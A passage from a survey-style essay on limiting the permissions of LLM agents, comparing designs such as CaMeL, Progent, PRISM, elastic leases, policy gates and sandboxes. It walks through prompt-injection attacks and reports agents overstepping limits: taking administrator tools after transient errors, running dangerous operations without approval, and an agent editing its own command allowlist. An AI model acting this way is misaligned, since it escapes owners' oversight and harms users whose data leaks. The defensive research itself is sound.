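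Tasks on a screen are harder to plan in advance. Foerster and colleagues' system retained up to 57 per cent of frontier models' performance on OSWorld, a benchmark of everyday computer tasks. Its plans averaged about 41 tool calls and 40 branches, compared with about 5 and 4 on AgentDojo, because the privileged model had to prepare for screens it could not see.

Defenders of these designs make two arguments. The first is that better models write better plans. *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues, 2026) tested five models with an extended version of CaMeL and found that the loss of usefulness tended to shrink as the models became more capable. The second is that a secure system should refuse some benchmark tasks. Garby and colleagues cite TypeGuard, a different design that completed 15 of 21 Slack tasks with its policies off and 8 with them on. CaMeL completed 7 under the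 same conditions. TypeGuard's developers noticed that many of the tasks required data to move in ways no secure policy would permit. If so, the security rule itself causes part of the lost usefulness, and a better implementation would not recover that part.

### Tasks that need all three properties

The hardest objection is that in some tasks, untrusted text is supposed to determine what the agent does. A user might ask an agent to pay a bill according to the instructions on it. The payee and amount are not available to the privileged model in advance, and a policy against untrusted payees would block the payment. FIDES, a related design, has its planner choose one action at a time while hiding tool outputs from it. Foerster and colleagues find that FIDES has the same difficulty when untrusted data specifies the sequence of actions.

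Models sometimes write plans that get around the restriction. Garby and colleagues ran CaMeL without policies on a task that involved reading a file and following its instructions precisely. The privileged model wrote a loop with a branch for every tool, so the file's contents determined which tool ran. Although the plan was fixed, anyone who controlled the file could direct the agent's actions, and two attacks succeeded this way.

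Garby and colleagues offer "endorsement" as a more careful exception. In LLMbda, their programming language for agents, a plan can mark an untrusted value as trusted. The model writes this mark into the plan before it sees outside data, and a reviewer can find it in the code. Their agent completed about as many banking tasks as CaMeL did without policies and resisted all but two of 1,296 attacks. Both successful attacks involved the same task, in which an attacker replaced the contents of a file containing payment instructions. Without endorsement the attack failed, but the agent could no longer do some legitimate tasks that relied on files.

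No label can distinguish a genuine bill from a false one if both arrive through the same channel, so someone has to judge the contents. Meta proposes human approval but acknowledges that some useful agents run in the background, where asking a person is disruptive or ineffective.

### Labels that spread and labels that disappear

A value computed from untrusted data is also untrusted. If a summary draws on forty messages and one comes from a stranger, the whole summary is labeled untrusted, as is anything the agent later computes from it. In a long task, a strict policy may eventually block nearly every useful action.

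Brewer and Nash handled a similar problem by exempting sanitised information, from which the firm had removed anything that could identify the company it concerned. FIDES can optionally let a value pass a policy if it has only a few possible answers, such as yes or no, because such a value can have only limited influence. Garby and colleagues object that nobody can tell from a particular run whether the value was harmless or a leak. A single "yes" can also approve a large payment. Endorsement makes the exception visible, but a careless planner can still endorse too much.

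Labels can also be missing where they are needed. CaMeL's interpreter labels a variable as secret only if the program changes it in a step that depends on a secret. Garby and colleagues show how a program can exploit this. A flag starts as "on", and the program turns it off only if an account balance is low. If the balance is high, the flag stays on without a secret label, and a later step can send an email that reveals that the balance is high. An attacker would first have to get the privileged model to write such a program, which limits the practical risk. *Operationalizing CaMeL* (2025) points out that CaMeL also trusts the initial prompt, so if a user pastes a stranger's email into the request, the privileged model treats it as an instruction from the user.

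The same thing happens automatically when agents call each other. Peters-Gill and colleagues connected three agents, each protected by CaMeL without policies. One coordinated the work, one read a database of job applicants, and one sent notifications. They planted an instruction in the database and asked the system to send a summary to a colleague on Slack. The coordinating and database agents followed their original plans, but the coordinating agent included the summary, which contained the planted instruction, in its request to the notification agent. That agent's privileged model treated the request as trusted and added an email to an outside address. An instruction in a public issue could reach an agent that reviews code in the same way.

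Peters-Gill and colleagues fixed this by sending instructions and data between agents through separate channels, so that the receiving agent's privileged model sees only the instructions. On their benchmark of multi-agent tasks, attacks succeeded 12.9 per cent of the time without CaMeL, 0.2 per cent when CaMeL protected each agent separately and 0.0 per cent with the separate channels. Protecting each agent separately stopped almost all of these attacks, but an attacker who knows how the agents pass messages can target the remaining gap.

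## Granting and withdrawing permissions while a task runs

CaMeL's fixed plans suit tasks whose steps are clear from the request. When the steps are unclear, as in fixing a failing build, the owner can either give the agent enough permissions at the start to deal with any cause or change its permissions as it works.

### A role that covers every task

Many companies give an agent a role, a bundle of permissions that stays the same from one task to the next. The role has to cover every task the agent might get, so during any one task the agent holds permissions it doesn't need. Roles also tend to grow. Microsoft describes a team that gives an agent a broad "Reader" role because it's quick and the job seems to involve only reading. Later the team wants the agent to fix the problems it finds. The team adds broader permissions than the new job needs instead of redesigning the role, and rarely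 reviews them afterward.

*Empirical Evaluation of Task-Based Permission Scoping Architecture for AI Agents* measures this fault. It uses 600 office tasks at a fictional company with six departments, each task labelled with the permissions it needs out of a possible 15. Each permission counts for 1, 2 or 3 points according to its risk, so an agent with all 15 has an exposure of 31 points. Limiting each agent to its department's role removed 27.9 per cent of the exposure. Also choosing permissions for each task increased the reduction to 84.4 per cent. The second figure somewhat overstates the benefit, because it also counts permissions that a task needed and wrongly lost.

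A just-in-time grant gives an agent a permission when its work requires it and removes it afterwards. Microsoft recommends giving the agent a stable identity and a stable, minimal role, then adding just-in-time grants as needed. It warns that temporary access with no expiry date becomes permanent in practice. Deciding what to grant is harder than issuing the grant, for which some tools already exist. Parkinson and colleagues note that GitHub can issue an app a token that covers only named repositories and permissions and expires after an hour.

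### Progent: rules that change during the task

In *Progent*, Shi, He and colleagues (2025) have a language model write the permissions for each task and ordinary code enforce them. A Progent rule allows or forbids calls to one tool under conditions on the call's arguments. For example, one rule allows the agent to send a Slack message if the recipient is "alice". A rule also states what happens after a refusal; by default, the agent receives an error message explaining the reason and continues the task. The code applies forbidding rules first and blocks any call that no rule allows. Such code, which runs outside the model and decides on each call by fixed rules, is a policy gate.

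In the main example, a user asks an agent to do whatever an email from Alice, headed "TODOs for the week", says:

1. From the request alone, the model writes a policy that allows a single search, for that sender and that subject.
2. The email asks for a summary of recent mail, posted to the user's Slack account. The model proposes adding tools for reading mail, looking up the account and sending Slack messages. This widens the policy, so somebody has to approve it.
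3. The lookup returns the account name "alice". The model proposes limiting Slack messages to that recipient. This only narrows the policy, so it takes effect at once.
4. One of the recent emails contains an injected instruction to forward the whole inbox to a stranger. If the model falls for it and proposes adding the tool for sending email, the policy would widen again. Without approval, the gate blocks the call.

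Let A(P) be the set of all calls that policy P allows. A new policy P′ takes effect automatically only if A(P′) ⊆ A(P). To check this, Progent uses an SMT solver, a program that checks whether any values can make a logical formula true. The solver looks for a call that P′ allows and P does not. If it finds one, the update counts as an expansion, even if it also removes other permissions. Shi and colleagues call the resulting guarantee monotonic confinement, meaning that the set of allowed calls can only stay the same or shrink between approvals.

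With gpt-4o both running the agent and writing the policies, Progent cut the attack success rate from 39.9 to 1.0 per cent on AgentDojo and from 70.3 to 3.9 per cent on ASB, another benchmark of injection attacks. The agents completed about as many tasks as before. These runs approved every expansion automatically, to imitate a careless user, so monotonic confinement blocked nothing. Most of the reduction came from the narrow policies the model wrote. On AgentDojo, a policy written from the request and never updated cut the rate to 2.5 per cent. When a careful person reviewed the first policy and every expansion, no attack succeeded.

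The researchers allowed harmless read-only tools for every task in advance, and only 6 per cent of the updates on AgentDojo then expanded the agent's permissions. This suggests that asking a person to approve expansions would take little of their time, but an owner who also wants to control reading should expect more requests.

Progent does not cover attacks that stay within the permissions a task needs, such as a page that leads a travel-booking agent to favour one valid hotel over another. *Trust Is Not a Score* (2026) adds that a call may satisfy every rule even though the evidence for it is out of date. For example, the rule about "alice" would still allow messages if that account name now belonged to someone else.

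### PRISM: taking tools away to see what happens

Progent's model judges from text which tools a task needs. Luo, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *PRISM*, remove tools in a test environment and observe whether the agent still succeeds. *Aletheia* does something similar with single permissions, but PRISM estimates a probability. It defines the necessity of a tool t for a task, given a set S of other available tools, as

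N(t) = Pr(success with S and t) − Pr(success with S but without t)

The researchers set which tools are available instead of observing which ones the agent uses. In one test, an assistant with 47 tools had to find a failed release in the deployment logs and file a bug report. Without the tool for reading cloud files, its success rate fell from 0.93 to 0.05, so that tool's necessity was 0.88. The tool that creates issues had a necessity of 0.85. The agent searched the logs with the command line in 31 per cent of ordinary runs, so a method based on past use would have kept the command line. But without it, the agent read copies of the logs in cloud storage and succeeded about as often. Under the role that PRISM produced, an attacker who planted instructions in a log could make the agent do nothing riskier than create an issue.

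Testing tools one at a time can be misleading. If either of two tools would do the job, each has a necessity near zero while the other is available, but the task fails if both are removed. Testing every combination is impossible, since 47 tools have about 140 trillion subsets. Luo and colleagues ran 512 trials per benchmark and trained a model to predict success with untried combinations. It was right 88.7 per cent of the time when one or two tools were missing, and 81.4 per cent of the time when only 20 to 40 per cent of the tools remained. The lower figure is more relevant because the final roles keep about 22 per cent of the tools.

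PRISM then groups tasks into roles, 6.7 on average, and chooses a role from the task description before the session starts. If it is unsure, it grants only the tools that the two likeliest roles share and asks the user about the others. This happened in 6.8 per cent of sessions. The tests covered 325 tasks and 160 tools from three benchmarks:

| | Full access | Progent | PRISM |
|---|---|---|---|
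| Tasks completed | 79.4% | 76.3% | 78.2% |
| Tools per role or session | 45.7 | 14.0 | 9.9 |
| Blast radius | 100% | 33.8% | 15.9% |
| Injections that led to a high-risk action (AgentDojo only) | 58.2% | 20.5% | 6.1% |

The blast radius is the share of high-risk tools an attacker could reach from the worst starting tool, moving between tools whenever one's output can feed the next. Agents completed slightly fewer tasks under PRISM than with full access, but the difference was not statistically significant.

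Luo and colleagues wrote Progent's policies from templates for each class of task, whereas its designers have a model write them, so the Progent column is not a fair test of Progent as its designers use it. Luo and colleagues also counted any high-risk action, while Shi and colleagues counted successful attacks. The comparison with full access is more informative, though it used old models such as GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Luo and colleagues concede that tools return less varied results in simulations than in production, so a tool that looks unnecessary in a trial may be needed in production. The trials also did not cover new kinds of task.

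### Showing a tool only when the next step requires it

A PRISM role lasts for a whole session, so an agent that needs to send one email at the end of a task has the sending tool from the start, including while it reads mail from strangers. *Capability Minimization as a Safety Primitive* proposes risk-aware causal gating, in which the set of tools the agent can see is recalculated before every step.

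Each tool has a description listing the facts it requires, the facts it produces and its level of risk. Risky tools also require an authorisation fact, for example that the user has confirmed the recipient. Before each step, ordinary code searches for the path from the present state to the goal with the lowest total weight, where risky tools add extra weight. It then shows the agent only the tools that the next step requires, and hides a risky tool until its authorisation fact is present. If the user wants a reply to Dana's email about the budget, the path is to search, read, draft and send, so the sending tool appears at the last step. The sending tool stays hidden throughout if the user wants only a summary.

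The main test used a program that obeyed every injected instruction whose tool it could see. With all tools visible, every attack succeeded. When the software selected which tools to show by need alone, 25 per cent of attacks succeeded, and when it also checked authorisation, none did. Tests with seven language models showed the same drop from 25 per cent to zero. The 25 per cent figure applies only to this benchmark, because the researchers had built a risky shortcut into 20 of the 80 tasks. The design almost guarantees the zero, since an agent cannot call a tool that the software withholds. That result holds only while attackers cannot forge the authorisation fact. When the researchers let injected text set that fact, the rate returned to 25 per cent.

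The gate also grants access to a tool without restricting how the agent uses it. An injected instruction could still change the address after the recipient is confirmed, and the paper lists wrong arguments among the attacks its method does not prevent. A Progent rule naming the recipient would close this gap, so the two methods could be combined.

The gate needs careful setup. When the penalty for risk was too small, half of the tasks that needed a risky tool failed. Each benchmark task also came with its goal already written as a fact, such as "email sent", but a real request must first be translated into that form. If the task is to fix a failing build, nobody can work out the path to the goal until the agent has found the cause.

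### Elastic least privilege

Parkinson and colleagues suggest charging an agent for each minute it holds extra permissions, and showing the price to the planner, the part of the agent that chooses its actions. The idea has a history among people. In 2004 the JASON report proposed risk tokens for the US intelligence community, with one token representing the risk of letting an average employee with Secret clearance read one document on screen for a day. Later schemes relied on staff saving their tokens because running out would attract an audit. An agent has no fear of an audit, so in this design the component that issues credentials has to enforce the budget. The design has five parts:

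- The baseline is what the agent holds at all times, free of charge.
- The envelope is the most it may hold unless its owner changes the policy.
- The ceiling is a set of combinations it may never assemble in one session, such as the three properties in Meta's Rule of Two.
- A lease is a permission above the baseline, granted for a limited time and withdrawn automatically.
- The budget pays for leases and refills slowly. When it runs out, the issuer withdraws every lease.

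The price per minute is

1/(1 − φ) × Σ h·w

where the sum runs over the leases the agent holds. The weights w are the earlier 1, 3 and 9 for reading, writing and administering. The share of a forbidden combination that the session has already accumulated is φ. With a combination of three properties, the multiplier 1/(1 − φ) is 1.5 after one property and 3 after two. At three it would be infinite, and the issuer refuses the request before working out any price. The factor h starts at 1 and rises when an agent makes many requests in a short time.

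The build simulation mentioned earlier shows how the price works. Its baseline lets the agent read public issues. These are untrusted input, so φ is already 1/3. Reading the public code adds no new property, but writing to a public repository does. The agent holds one lease for six minutes and both for another six:

| Minutes | Leases held | Multiplier | Units per minute | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
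| 40–46 | Read code | 1.5 | 1.5 × 1 = 1.5 | 9 |
| 46–52 | Read and write code | 3 | 3 × (1 + 1.22 × 3) ≈ 14 | 84 |

The factor h for the write lease is 1.22, slightly above 1, because the agent had made another request six minutes earlier. The total is 93 units, compared with 3 × (1 + 3) × 20 = 240 units if the agent had taken both permissions at the start and held them for 20 minutes.

A lease with weight w may last at most 60/w minutes, which allows an hour for reading, 20 minutes for writing and 6 minutes 40 seconds for administering. Because the limit shrinks in proportion to the weight, all three leases use the same number of units if they run their full length. At a constant multiplier of 1.5, each uses 90 units.

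The simulation also includes an attack on an agent whose budget of 600 units refills at 5 a minute. While the agent summarises issues, an injected instruction makes it request one private repository after another. Its use of the budget rises from 3.5 to 49.3 units per minute, and after eight repositories it has too little left to add a ninth. The owner then receives one request covering 22 repositories, which looks odd for an issue summary. Soon afterwards the budget runs out and all eight leases end. By then the agent has held each repository for 11 to 18 minutes, long enough to read it, but the ceiling stops it from publishing what it read. The budget alone would have been poor protection. Parkinson and colleagues acknowledge that it limits exposure but not harm, since a disclosure can take seconds.

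Elastic least privilege has been proposed but not tested. Parkinson and colleagues chose the numbers in their simulation to illustrate the model, and they say the results should not be read as empirical. It is not known whether a planner would respond to prices at all. It might ignore them, or do the task badly to save units. Parkinson and colleagues propose comparing agents that get no signal, agents instructed to prefer lower privilege, agents that see prices, and agents with an enforced budget. The limits would hold even if planners ignored the prices, but only if everything the agent can do has to go through the issuer. Few existing deployments are likely to meet that condition.

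An owner could still gradually give the agent a broad role through additions that are each reasonable. If the agent leases the same permission in task after task, an audit flags it as a possible addition to the baseline. The owner decides whether to add it, so the growth that Microsoft describes would at least be visible.

### An estimate that can be wrong or manipulated

In automated designs, a model often judges what a task needs by reading text, but it can only approximate the minimal set of actions. *Taming Various Privilege Escalation in LLM-Based Agent Systems* (Ji, Wu and colleagues, 2026) concedes that this set is "oracle-defined and often not known in advance".

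In *Empirical Evaluation*, Claude Haiku 4.5 granted at least one unnecessary permission in 42 of 100 test tasks and withheld a necessary one in 11. RoBERTa-large, a much smaller model trained for this job, granted an unnecessary permission in 23 tasks and withheld a necessary one in 21. Adjusting either model to grant more or fewer permissions reduced one kind of error but increased the other. The standard for use in a company, set before the experiment, was a precision of at least 0.90 and a missing permission in fewer than 10 per cent of tasks. Neither model met it at any of the six settings. The tasks were invented and had short descriptions, and newer models may well do better. But frontier models also make both kinds of error, so, as *Trust Is Not a Score* points out, the problem is not simply that a model is too cautious or too permissive.

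Judging one concrete action seems easier than predicting every permission a task will need. *SkillScope* (2026) reports about 93 per cent precision and recall when deciding whether an action exceeds what the task needs. Tests of the two approaches differ too much for a direct comparison, but the result favours making decisions during the task over making them all beforehand.

Errors that an attacker tries to cause are a bigger problem than honest ones. The classifier in *Empirical Evaluation* reads the task description, so a poisoned description leads it to grant too much access. This can happen when one agent turns a public issue into a work order for another. Progent's first policy is safe from this kind of attack as long as the user's request is clean, but its updates depend on what the agent reads. In Shi and colleagues' example, the legitimate reason to add the Slack tool and the malicious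 reason to add the email tool both arrive by email. The solver can prove that each change widens the policy, but it cannot determine which one the user wants.

Shi and colleagues tried attacks aimed at the updates themselves, such as injected text telling the model to allow all tools. Success rates rose only marginally, even with automatic approval. This is encouraging, but the evidence covers only three kinds of attack, and others may succeed more often. Progent passes important decisions to an approver. People often approve such requests too readily, and models make mistakes in that role too. According to *Task-Conditioned Least-Privilege Learning for Executable Terminal and MCP Agents*, Anthropic's permission classifier missed 17 per cent of 52 selected actions in which an agent had gone too far.

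A sensible response is to let the estimate change permissions only within limits that it cannot alter. In *AgentBetta* (2026), the controller may infer that an operation would help, but can add it only from a list set outside the agent. The envelope in elastic least privilege has the same function. Such limits are coarse, however. In *Empirical Evaluation*, protection depended on fixed prohibitions when the classifier was bypassed. These prohibitions removed only 11.5 to 13.6 per cent of the exposure in three departments' roles and blocked 6 to 31 per cent of legitimate tasks.

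Other designs do not use the estimate. Ji and colleagues label agents, tools and databases in advance and apply fixed policies to the paths between them. They report that no benchmark attack succeeded and that agents completed about as many tasks as unprotected agents did. But these policies do not account for what the task needs, so an unnecessary action can pass if it follows an allowed path. *AgentCap* (2026) uses rules written for each area of the AgentDojo benchmark, including bans on dangerous pairs of permissions, and frozen before the tests. The researchers had access to the benchmark's task descriptions when they wrote the rules, but a company whose staff can ask an agent for anything has no such list.

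*Threat Landscape of Vibe Coding and the Road to Secure Autonomy* (2026) recommends deriving permissions from the developer's task and issuing a short-lived credential for each operation. It notes that nobody has tested how well runtime policy checks work in software repositories, where documentation often contains real commands. A setup guide's instruction to run a script looks much like an injected one.

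### Who pays for a wrong grant

If a grant is too narrow, the user is affected at once, because the task fails or waits until somebody approves the missing permission. The approver loses time too, and the agent may use up many steps looking for another way. How much time and effort is lost depends partly on what the agent learns from a refusal. Progent gives the agent a reason for the refusal. *Permission Denied* (2026) describes Boundary-Bench, a test in which coding agents encounter limits on files, network and privileges only as ordinary program errors. The benchmark measures the effect on their success and cost. Attackers can also exploit narrow grants. For example, an agent hijacked by prompt injection could deliberately drain an elastic budget, leaving none for legitimate work.

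When a grant is too wide, the task usually still succeeds and nobody notices the extra permissions. The harm comes later, if an injection or a mistake leads the agent to use them, and it often falls on people who had no part in the decision, such as customers whose records leak. This probably explains much of why roles accumulate permissions, since a team hears about every false denial and almost never about an unnecessary permission.

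*Dynamic Capability Scoping for Enterprise AI Agents* (2026) argues that it is better in principle to withhold too many permissions than to grant too many, because withholding only degrades the task, while a surplus permission gives an attacker more to use. Based on the two models' error rates, replacing Claude Haiku 4.5 with RoBERTa-large would leave about 190 fewer tasks per 1,000 with a surplus permission, but about 100 more without a permission they need. The replacement is worthwhile if an average surplus permission does more than about half as much expected harm as an average blocked task. That is almost certainly the case for permission to send money, and almost certainly not for permission to read a public wiki.

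*Dynamic Capability Scoping* therefore expects companies to decide doubtful cases by risk, denying high-risk tools and permitting low-risk ones. It also expects a system that actually blocks calls to lean towards granting more overall, because refusals disrupt work. This compromise is reasonable when the company's own data is at stake, but harder to defend when the agent holds other people's data, because those people carry most of the risk while the company saves the time.

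## Why the check has to sit outside the model

Once an owner has decided which permissions an agent should have, something must enforce that decision on each call. The maintainer of the software project could put the limit in the agent's instructions, for example by telling it never to delete a file without approval. Or a policy gate could stand between the model and its tools and refuse any deletion that nobody has approved. The instruction is cheaper, and it covers cases for which nobody has written a rule. The argument for the gate has three premises:

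1. A model follows an instruction at some rate, which may be high but falls short of 100 per cent.
2. The rate differs between models and between runs, and it changes under attack.
3. A limit on authority has to hold for every call.

If all three are true, an instruction can make a forbidden call less likely but cannot serve as the limit.

### Choosing the stronger tool

ToolPrivBench, the 544-scenario benchmark mentioned earlier, tests how agents use privileges when nobody is attacking them. In *When Lower Privileges Suffice*, Yang, Bu and colleagues (2026) gave agents a task and six tools, three with lower privileges and three with higher ones. Each tool could complete the task alone. Two models checked this for every tool, and human reviewers then discarded doubtful scenarios. An agent that used a higher-privilege tool before trying every lower-privilege one had therefore used more privilege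 than it needed.

Of the six models above 30 per cent, Qwen3-8B, a small open model, did this most often, in 64.9 per cent of scenarios. Claude 4.6 Sonnet had the lowest rate, about 2.6 per cent summed across the five types of risk.

Much of the problem came from harmless failures. The first call to a weaker tool always returned a temporary error, such as a lost connection, but a second call to the same tool would have worked. In one scenario, an agent had to enrol a student in a biology course. The ordinary enrolment tool returned a message to retry because its gateway was momentarily unreachable, but the agent switched to an administrator's tool that skipped every enrolment check. GPT-5.2 started with a stronger tool in only 5 scenarios, but it switched to a stronger tool after trying one weaker tool in 13 scenarios and after trying two in 35.

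Real tools do not fail every time on first use, and the stronger tools in these simulations never failed, so the rates are probably higher than an owner would see in ordinary work. Still, temporary errors are common enough that an agent should not respond to one by taking administrator rights.

Yang and colleagues then added a security principle to the agents' instructions, telling them to prefer the weakest adequate tool and to retry at the same level before moving up. This reduced over-privileged choices in the three small Qwen models they tested, but the effect weakened once the weaker tools began to fail. General safety training did not reliably help either. AgentAlign, which teaches agents to refuse harmful requests, cut one model's score for harmful behaviour from 41.9 to 6.7 per cent, but its rate of over-privileged choices rose from 50.4 to 60.7 per cent. Refusing harmful requests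 and using no more privilege than a harmless task needs seem to be separate behaviours.

### The same instruction, five times over

*Separation of Duties for Privileged LLM Agents* (Jing, 2026) tested Claude Opus 5, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash and GPT-6 Astra with the same prompt, which explicitly required approval before any dangerous action. Each model judged 150 cases five times, for a total of 2,250 calls. The models allowed 78.1 per cent of the openly dangerous operations and 94.7 per cent of the disguised ones.

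In these figures, Jing counted a request for approval as if the operation had gone ahead, because an agent working alone might approve its own request. But the prompt told the models to ask, so the 78.1 per cent includes some cases where they followed the instruction and overstates how often they ignored it.

At least one model still disobeyed often. GPT-6 Astra chose to execute in 67.3 per cent of its calls and asked in the rest, never refusing. Even if it executed every harmless case and every case in which Jing had deliberately broken part of the system, it must have executed about 55 per cent of the remaining calls, all of them dangerous or illegitimate, without asking. The other two models also erred in the opposite direction by asking for confirmation on harmless tasks, Claude Opus 5 in 28.0 per cent of calls and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash in 62.7 per cent.

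The results support the second premise more directly. Depending on the model, all five answers agreed in only 48.7 to 71.3 per cent of cases, even though Jing had set the temperature, which controls the randomness in a model's choice of words, to zero. A maintainer who saw the instruction work once would have learned little about whether it would work on the next run.

Attackers add another source of variation. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (2026), a paper by researchers at Meta, the AI security company Gray Swan AI and other organisations, describes a public competition in which 464 people made 272,000 attempts to plant instructions for agents built on 13 frontier models. About 3.2 per cent succeeded. The success rate ranged from 0.5 per cent for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5 per cent for Gemini 2.5 Pro. Even the most resistant model gives weak protection against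 an attacker who can keep sending messages.

A model's stated suspicion is not a dependable safeguard. In a test reported in *Instruction Self-Arbitration Is Not a Trust Boundary* (2026), some models described the claim behind a tool call as forged and then made the call in the same response, which accounted for 25 of 509 executed calls. Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.6 did hold back after detecting a forgery, but no defence written into the prompt worked across all the models tested.

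### When one call is enough

The third premise concerns the purpose of a limit, and it applies more to some of an agent's actions than to others. An owner can tolerate an agent that sometimes reads a public page it didn't need, but a single wrong call that deletes a database or sends money is enough to do the damage. *Kairos* (2026) notes that an effect on an outside party becomes irreversible as soon as the message is sent.

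Christodorescu and colleagues argue for a check outside the model by analogy with an older form of memory protection. Processors can mark a region of memory as data, which prevents anything in it from running as a program. Other defences depend on this mark and would provide little protection if the processor enforced it only most of the time. Likewise, a monitor that correctly denies 99 per cent of forbidden requests lets through about ten in every thousand, and an attacker will search for those ten rather than pick requests at random. No one can currently prove that a language model will always enforce a policy, although engineers can prove this for some small conventional programs.

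Ordinary code also fails, but in a different way from a model. *Treating the Model as an Untrusted Component* (2026) argues that a gate's guarantee can be stated as a set of permitted actions, whatever the model behind it does. A faulty rule gives the same wrong answer on every run, so a tester can reproduce the fault and a developer can correct it. An attacker who finds the fault first can also exploit it every time. Fixed rules make errors easier to find, but not necessarily rare.

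### Where every call has to pass

Complete mediation is the 1975 rule that every access must be checked. For an agent, the natural place for that check is after the model has written a call with all its arguments and before any software carries it out. *The Claws in Plain Sight* (2026) describes a monitor at this point. It treats the model's prose and the documents the model has read as untrusted, and it gives no weight to claims of authority inside the arguments. If an injected email leads a model to add "the user has approved this" to a request to send invoices, the monitor's decision is the same as it would be without those words.

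Such a gate protects nothing if the agent can rewrite it. Christodorescu and colleagues describe an attack on Amp, Sourcegraph's coding agent. Amp could edit its own settings file, which listed the commands it could run without asking. A prompt injection made it add commands to the list. The owner should therefore keep the gate and its rules somewhere the agent cannot write.

A gate can also apply its rules correctly and still fail because a rule is wrong. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, required human approval for many commands that could send data to unknown addresses, but its developers had left out one ordinary network command. An injected instruction caused the agent to send out secret keys with that command.

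A tool call also may not show what will happen. A browser agent makes calls such as "click here", which could open a menu or confirm a payment. So ceLLMate, a design that Christodorescu and colleagues discuss, checks the web requests that a browser sends instead of the clicks that cause them. The same problem arises when a coding agent runs a script, because the gate checks only the command that starts it. According to *Kairos*, monitors placed where software dispatches tool calls capture only the actions that an agent declares.

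A sandbox deals with part of this gap. It is a set of limits that the operating system places on a running program, such as which folders it may write to. The operating system enforces these limits when the program tries to write, so they apply even if the original command looked harmless. A sandbox therefore limits the agent's effective authority, including what it can do through scripts it starts. It does not limit a remote service that has already accepted a valid token, so a sandboxed agent with a working mail tool can still send the invoices.

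### Four roles and a sandbox

Jing built a system of this kind and measured how much each part contributed. It divides the path from proposal to action among four roles:

1. The planner drafts an action. It can submit an ordinary command or a structured request, which names an operation from a fixed list, the full file paths and the arguments.
2. The policy gate checks the action against 17 rules and returns allow, ask or deny. "Ask" requires a person to approve on the spot, and silence counts as refusal.
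3. The executor checks the approval again and runs the action.
4. The auditor reviews the log at intervals and reports anything unresolved.

Because the request is structured, the gate does not have to interpret command syntax, which can express the same operation in many ways. The agent cannot write to the policy, the log or the gate itself. Jing assumed that the agent was hostile, or that an attacker had taken control of it through prompt injection.

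The benchmark has 313 cases: 54 ordinary tasks, 74 openly dangerous operations, 122 disguised ones, 31 attempts to misuse approvals and 32 deliberate faults in the system. The headline attack rates come from the 117 disguised operations that could have run.

| Configuration | Attacks allowed | Ordinary tasks denied |
|---|---|---|
| Direct execution | 98.3% | 0% |
| Gate that reads command text | 43.6% | 0% |
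| All four roles | 30.8% | 0% |
| All four roles and the sandbox | 7.7% | 11.1% |

Moving the decision out of the model was not enough, because the full set of roles still let through 36 of the 117 attacks. The sandbox stopped 27 of those 36. It was the only difference between the last two configurations compared, so Jing can attribute that drop to it. Much of the protection therefore came from an ordinary operating system feature rather than the new architecture. The earlier steps each changed several things at once, so their separate effects are unclear.

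The false denials also came from the sandbox, which refused 6 of the 54 ordinary tasks (11.1 per cent), while the gate refused none. The gate allowed writing to the workspace and to a folder for temporary files, but the sandbox allowed writing only to the session's own folder. An owner could avoid some of these refusals by making the two boundaries match. The 11.1 per cent does not include ordinary tasks that would have had to wait for a person's approval, because a request for approval counts as execution here too. This also makes the attack figures pessimistic, since a careful person would have rejected some of the attacks counted as executed.

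Checks outside the model can sometimes make an agent more useful. *Reason Less, Verify More* (2026) describes small tests of a call's arguments and of the current state of a database. On its benchmark, these tests could raise the share of tasks completed, because an unnoticed wrong write would have made some tasks impossible to finish, while refusing the call in time gave the agent another chance.

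### Altered and reused approvals

An approval protects little if something changes between the decision and the action. In Jing's first version, the gate approved a description of what the agent intended to do. The agent could get approval and then replace the file before the executor ran it. Two of seven tests of this swap deleted a decoy file that Jing had placed as a target.

The remedy is to tie the approval to the exact contents of the file. The gate computes a digest, a short value that changes if any character of the file changes, and the executor computes it again immediately before running the file. With this check, none of the seven tests ran. Across all 31 cases that misused approvals, the share blocked rose from 61.3 to 90.3 per cent. The check made no difference to the disguised operations, because nobody had altered anything after approval. The monitor in *The Claws in Plain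 Sight* uses the same technique for tool calls. A confirmation covers one complete call, and changing any argument cancels it, so an agent cannot use approval for a £50 payment to pay £500.

Approvals also have to expire once used. A later version of Jing's system blocked only 77.8 per cent of the agent's attempts to reuse an old approval. After Jing made each approval valid for a single use, the system blocked all of them. The executor records that an approval has been used, so a failure elsewhere in the system cannot make it usable again.

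The benchmark exposed four faults that reviews of the design had missed, including these two. In the third, an undefined variable caused an error whenever the agent asked for certain operations. The system turned the error into a refusal, so a broken feature looked like strict enforcement. The fourth caused records to disappear from the log when several processes wrote to it at once. The loss was 9.66 per cent with two processes and 31.32 per cent with eight, and an auditor who relied on the log would have had no sign of the missing actions. Locking the file during each write stopped the losses but made writing about four and a half times slower.

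### How far to trust the figures

Jing, an independent researcher, designed both the system and the benchmark and ran the tests on a single Windows computer. The test cases stayed fixed from the start, but Jing revised the system over several versions as the cases exposed its faults. The final figures therefore come from the same cases that were used to improve the system, and new attacks might succeed more often.

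The 7.7 per cent also comes from a model of the sandbox's behaviour, not from running every case. To check it, Jing ran 94 of the disguised commands in the real sandbox. Of the 66 that gave usable results, 5 took effect, or 7.6 per cent. The close match is mostly coincidence, as the model had also predicted that five of the 94 commands would take effect, but not the five that did. Of those that did, three deleted files inside the workspace, where the sandbox allowed it, and one escaped and deleted a file outside the workspace.

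A paired test gives better evidence for the sandbox. Jing ran 88 commands with the real sandbox on and again with it off. Turning it off let 45 more commands run, and no command ran only with it on. The claim that the sandbox blocks many attacks therefore seems well supported, but the exact rate for the whole system is not.

The comparison with the three prompted models is also inexact, because they judged a sample of 150 cases while the system was tested on the full benchmark. Claude Opus 5 allowed 53 of the 59 disguised operations in its sample, and the complete system allowed 9 of 117. A gap that wide is unlikely to come just from the choice of cases. But the complete system combines a gate with a sandbox, so comparing it with an instructed model cannot show how much an owner would gain from the gate alone.

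### A permitted call for the wrong purpose

A gate checks a call against its rules, but some harmful calls break no rule. Suppose the project's agent may post comments on public issues, and an injected instruction makes it tell users that a serious security flaw is harmless. The gate lets the comment through because the tool, the repository and the comment's length all follow the rules, although the content is false. Similarly, a gate in front of the protected branch can confirm that the tests passed, but not that a change resolves the issue.

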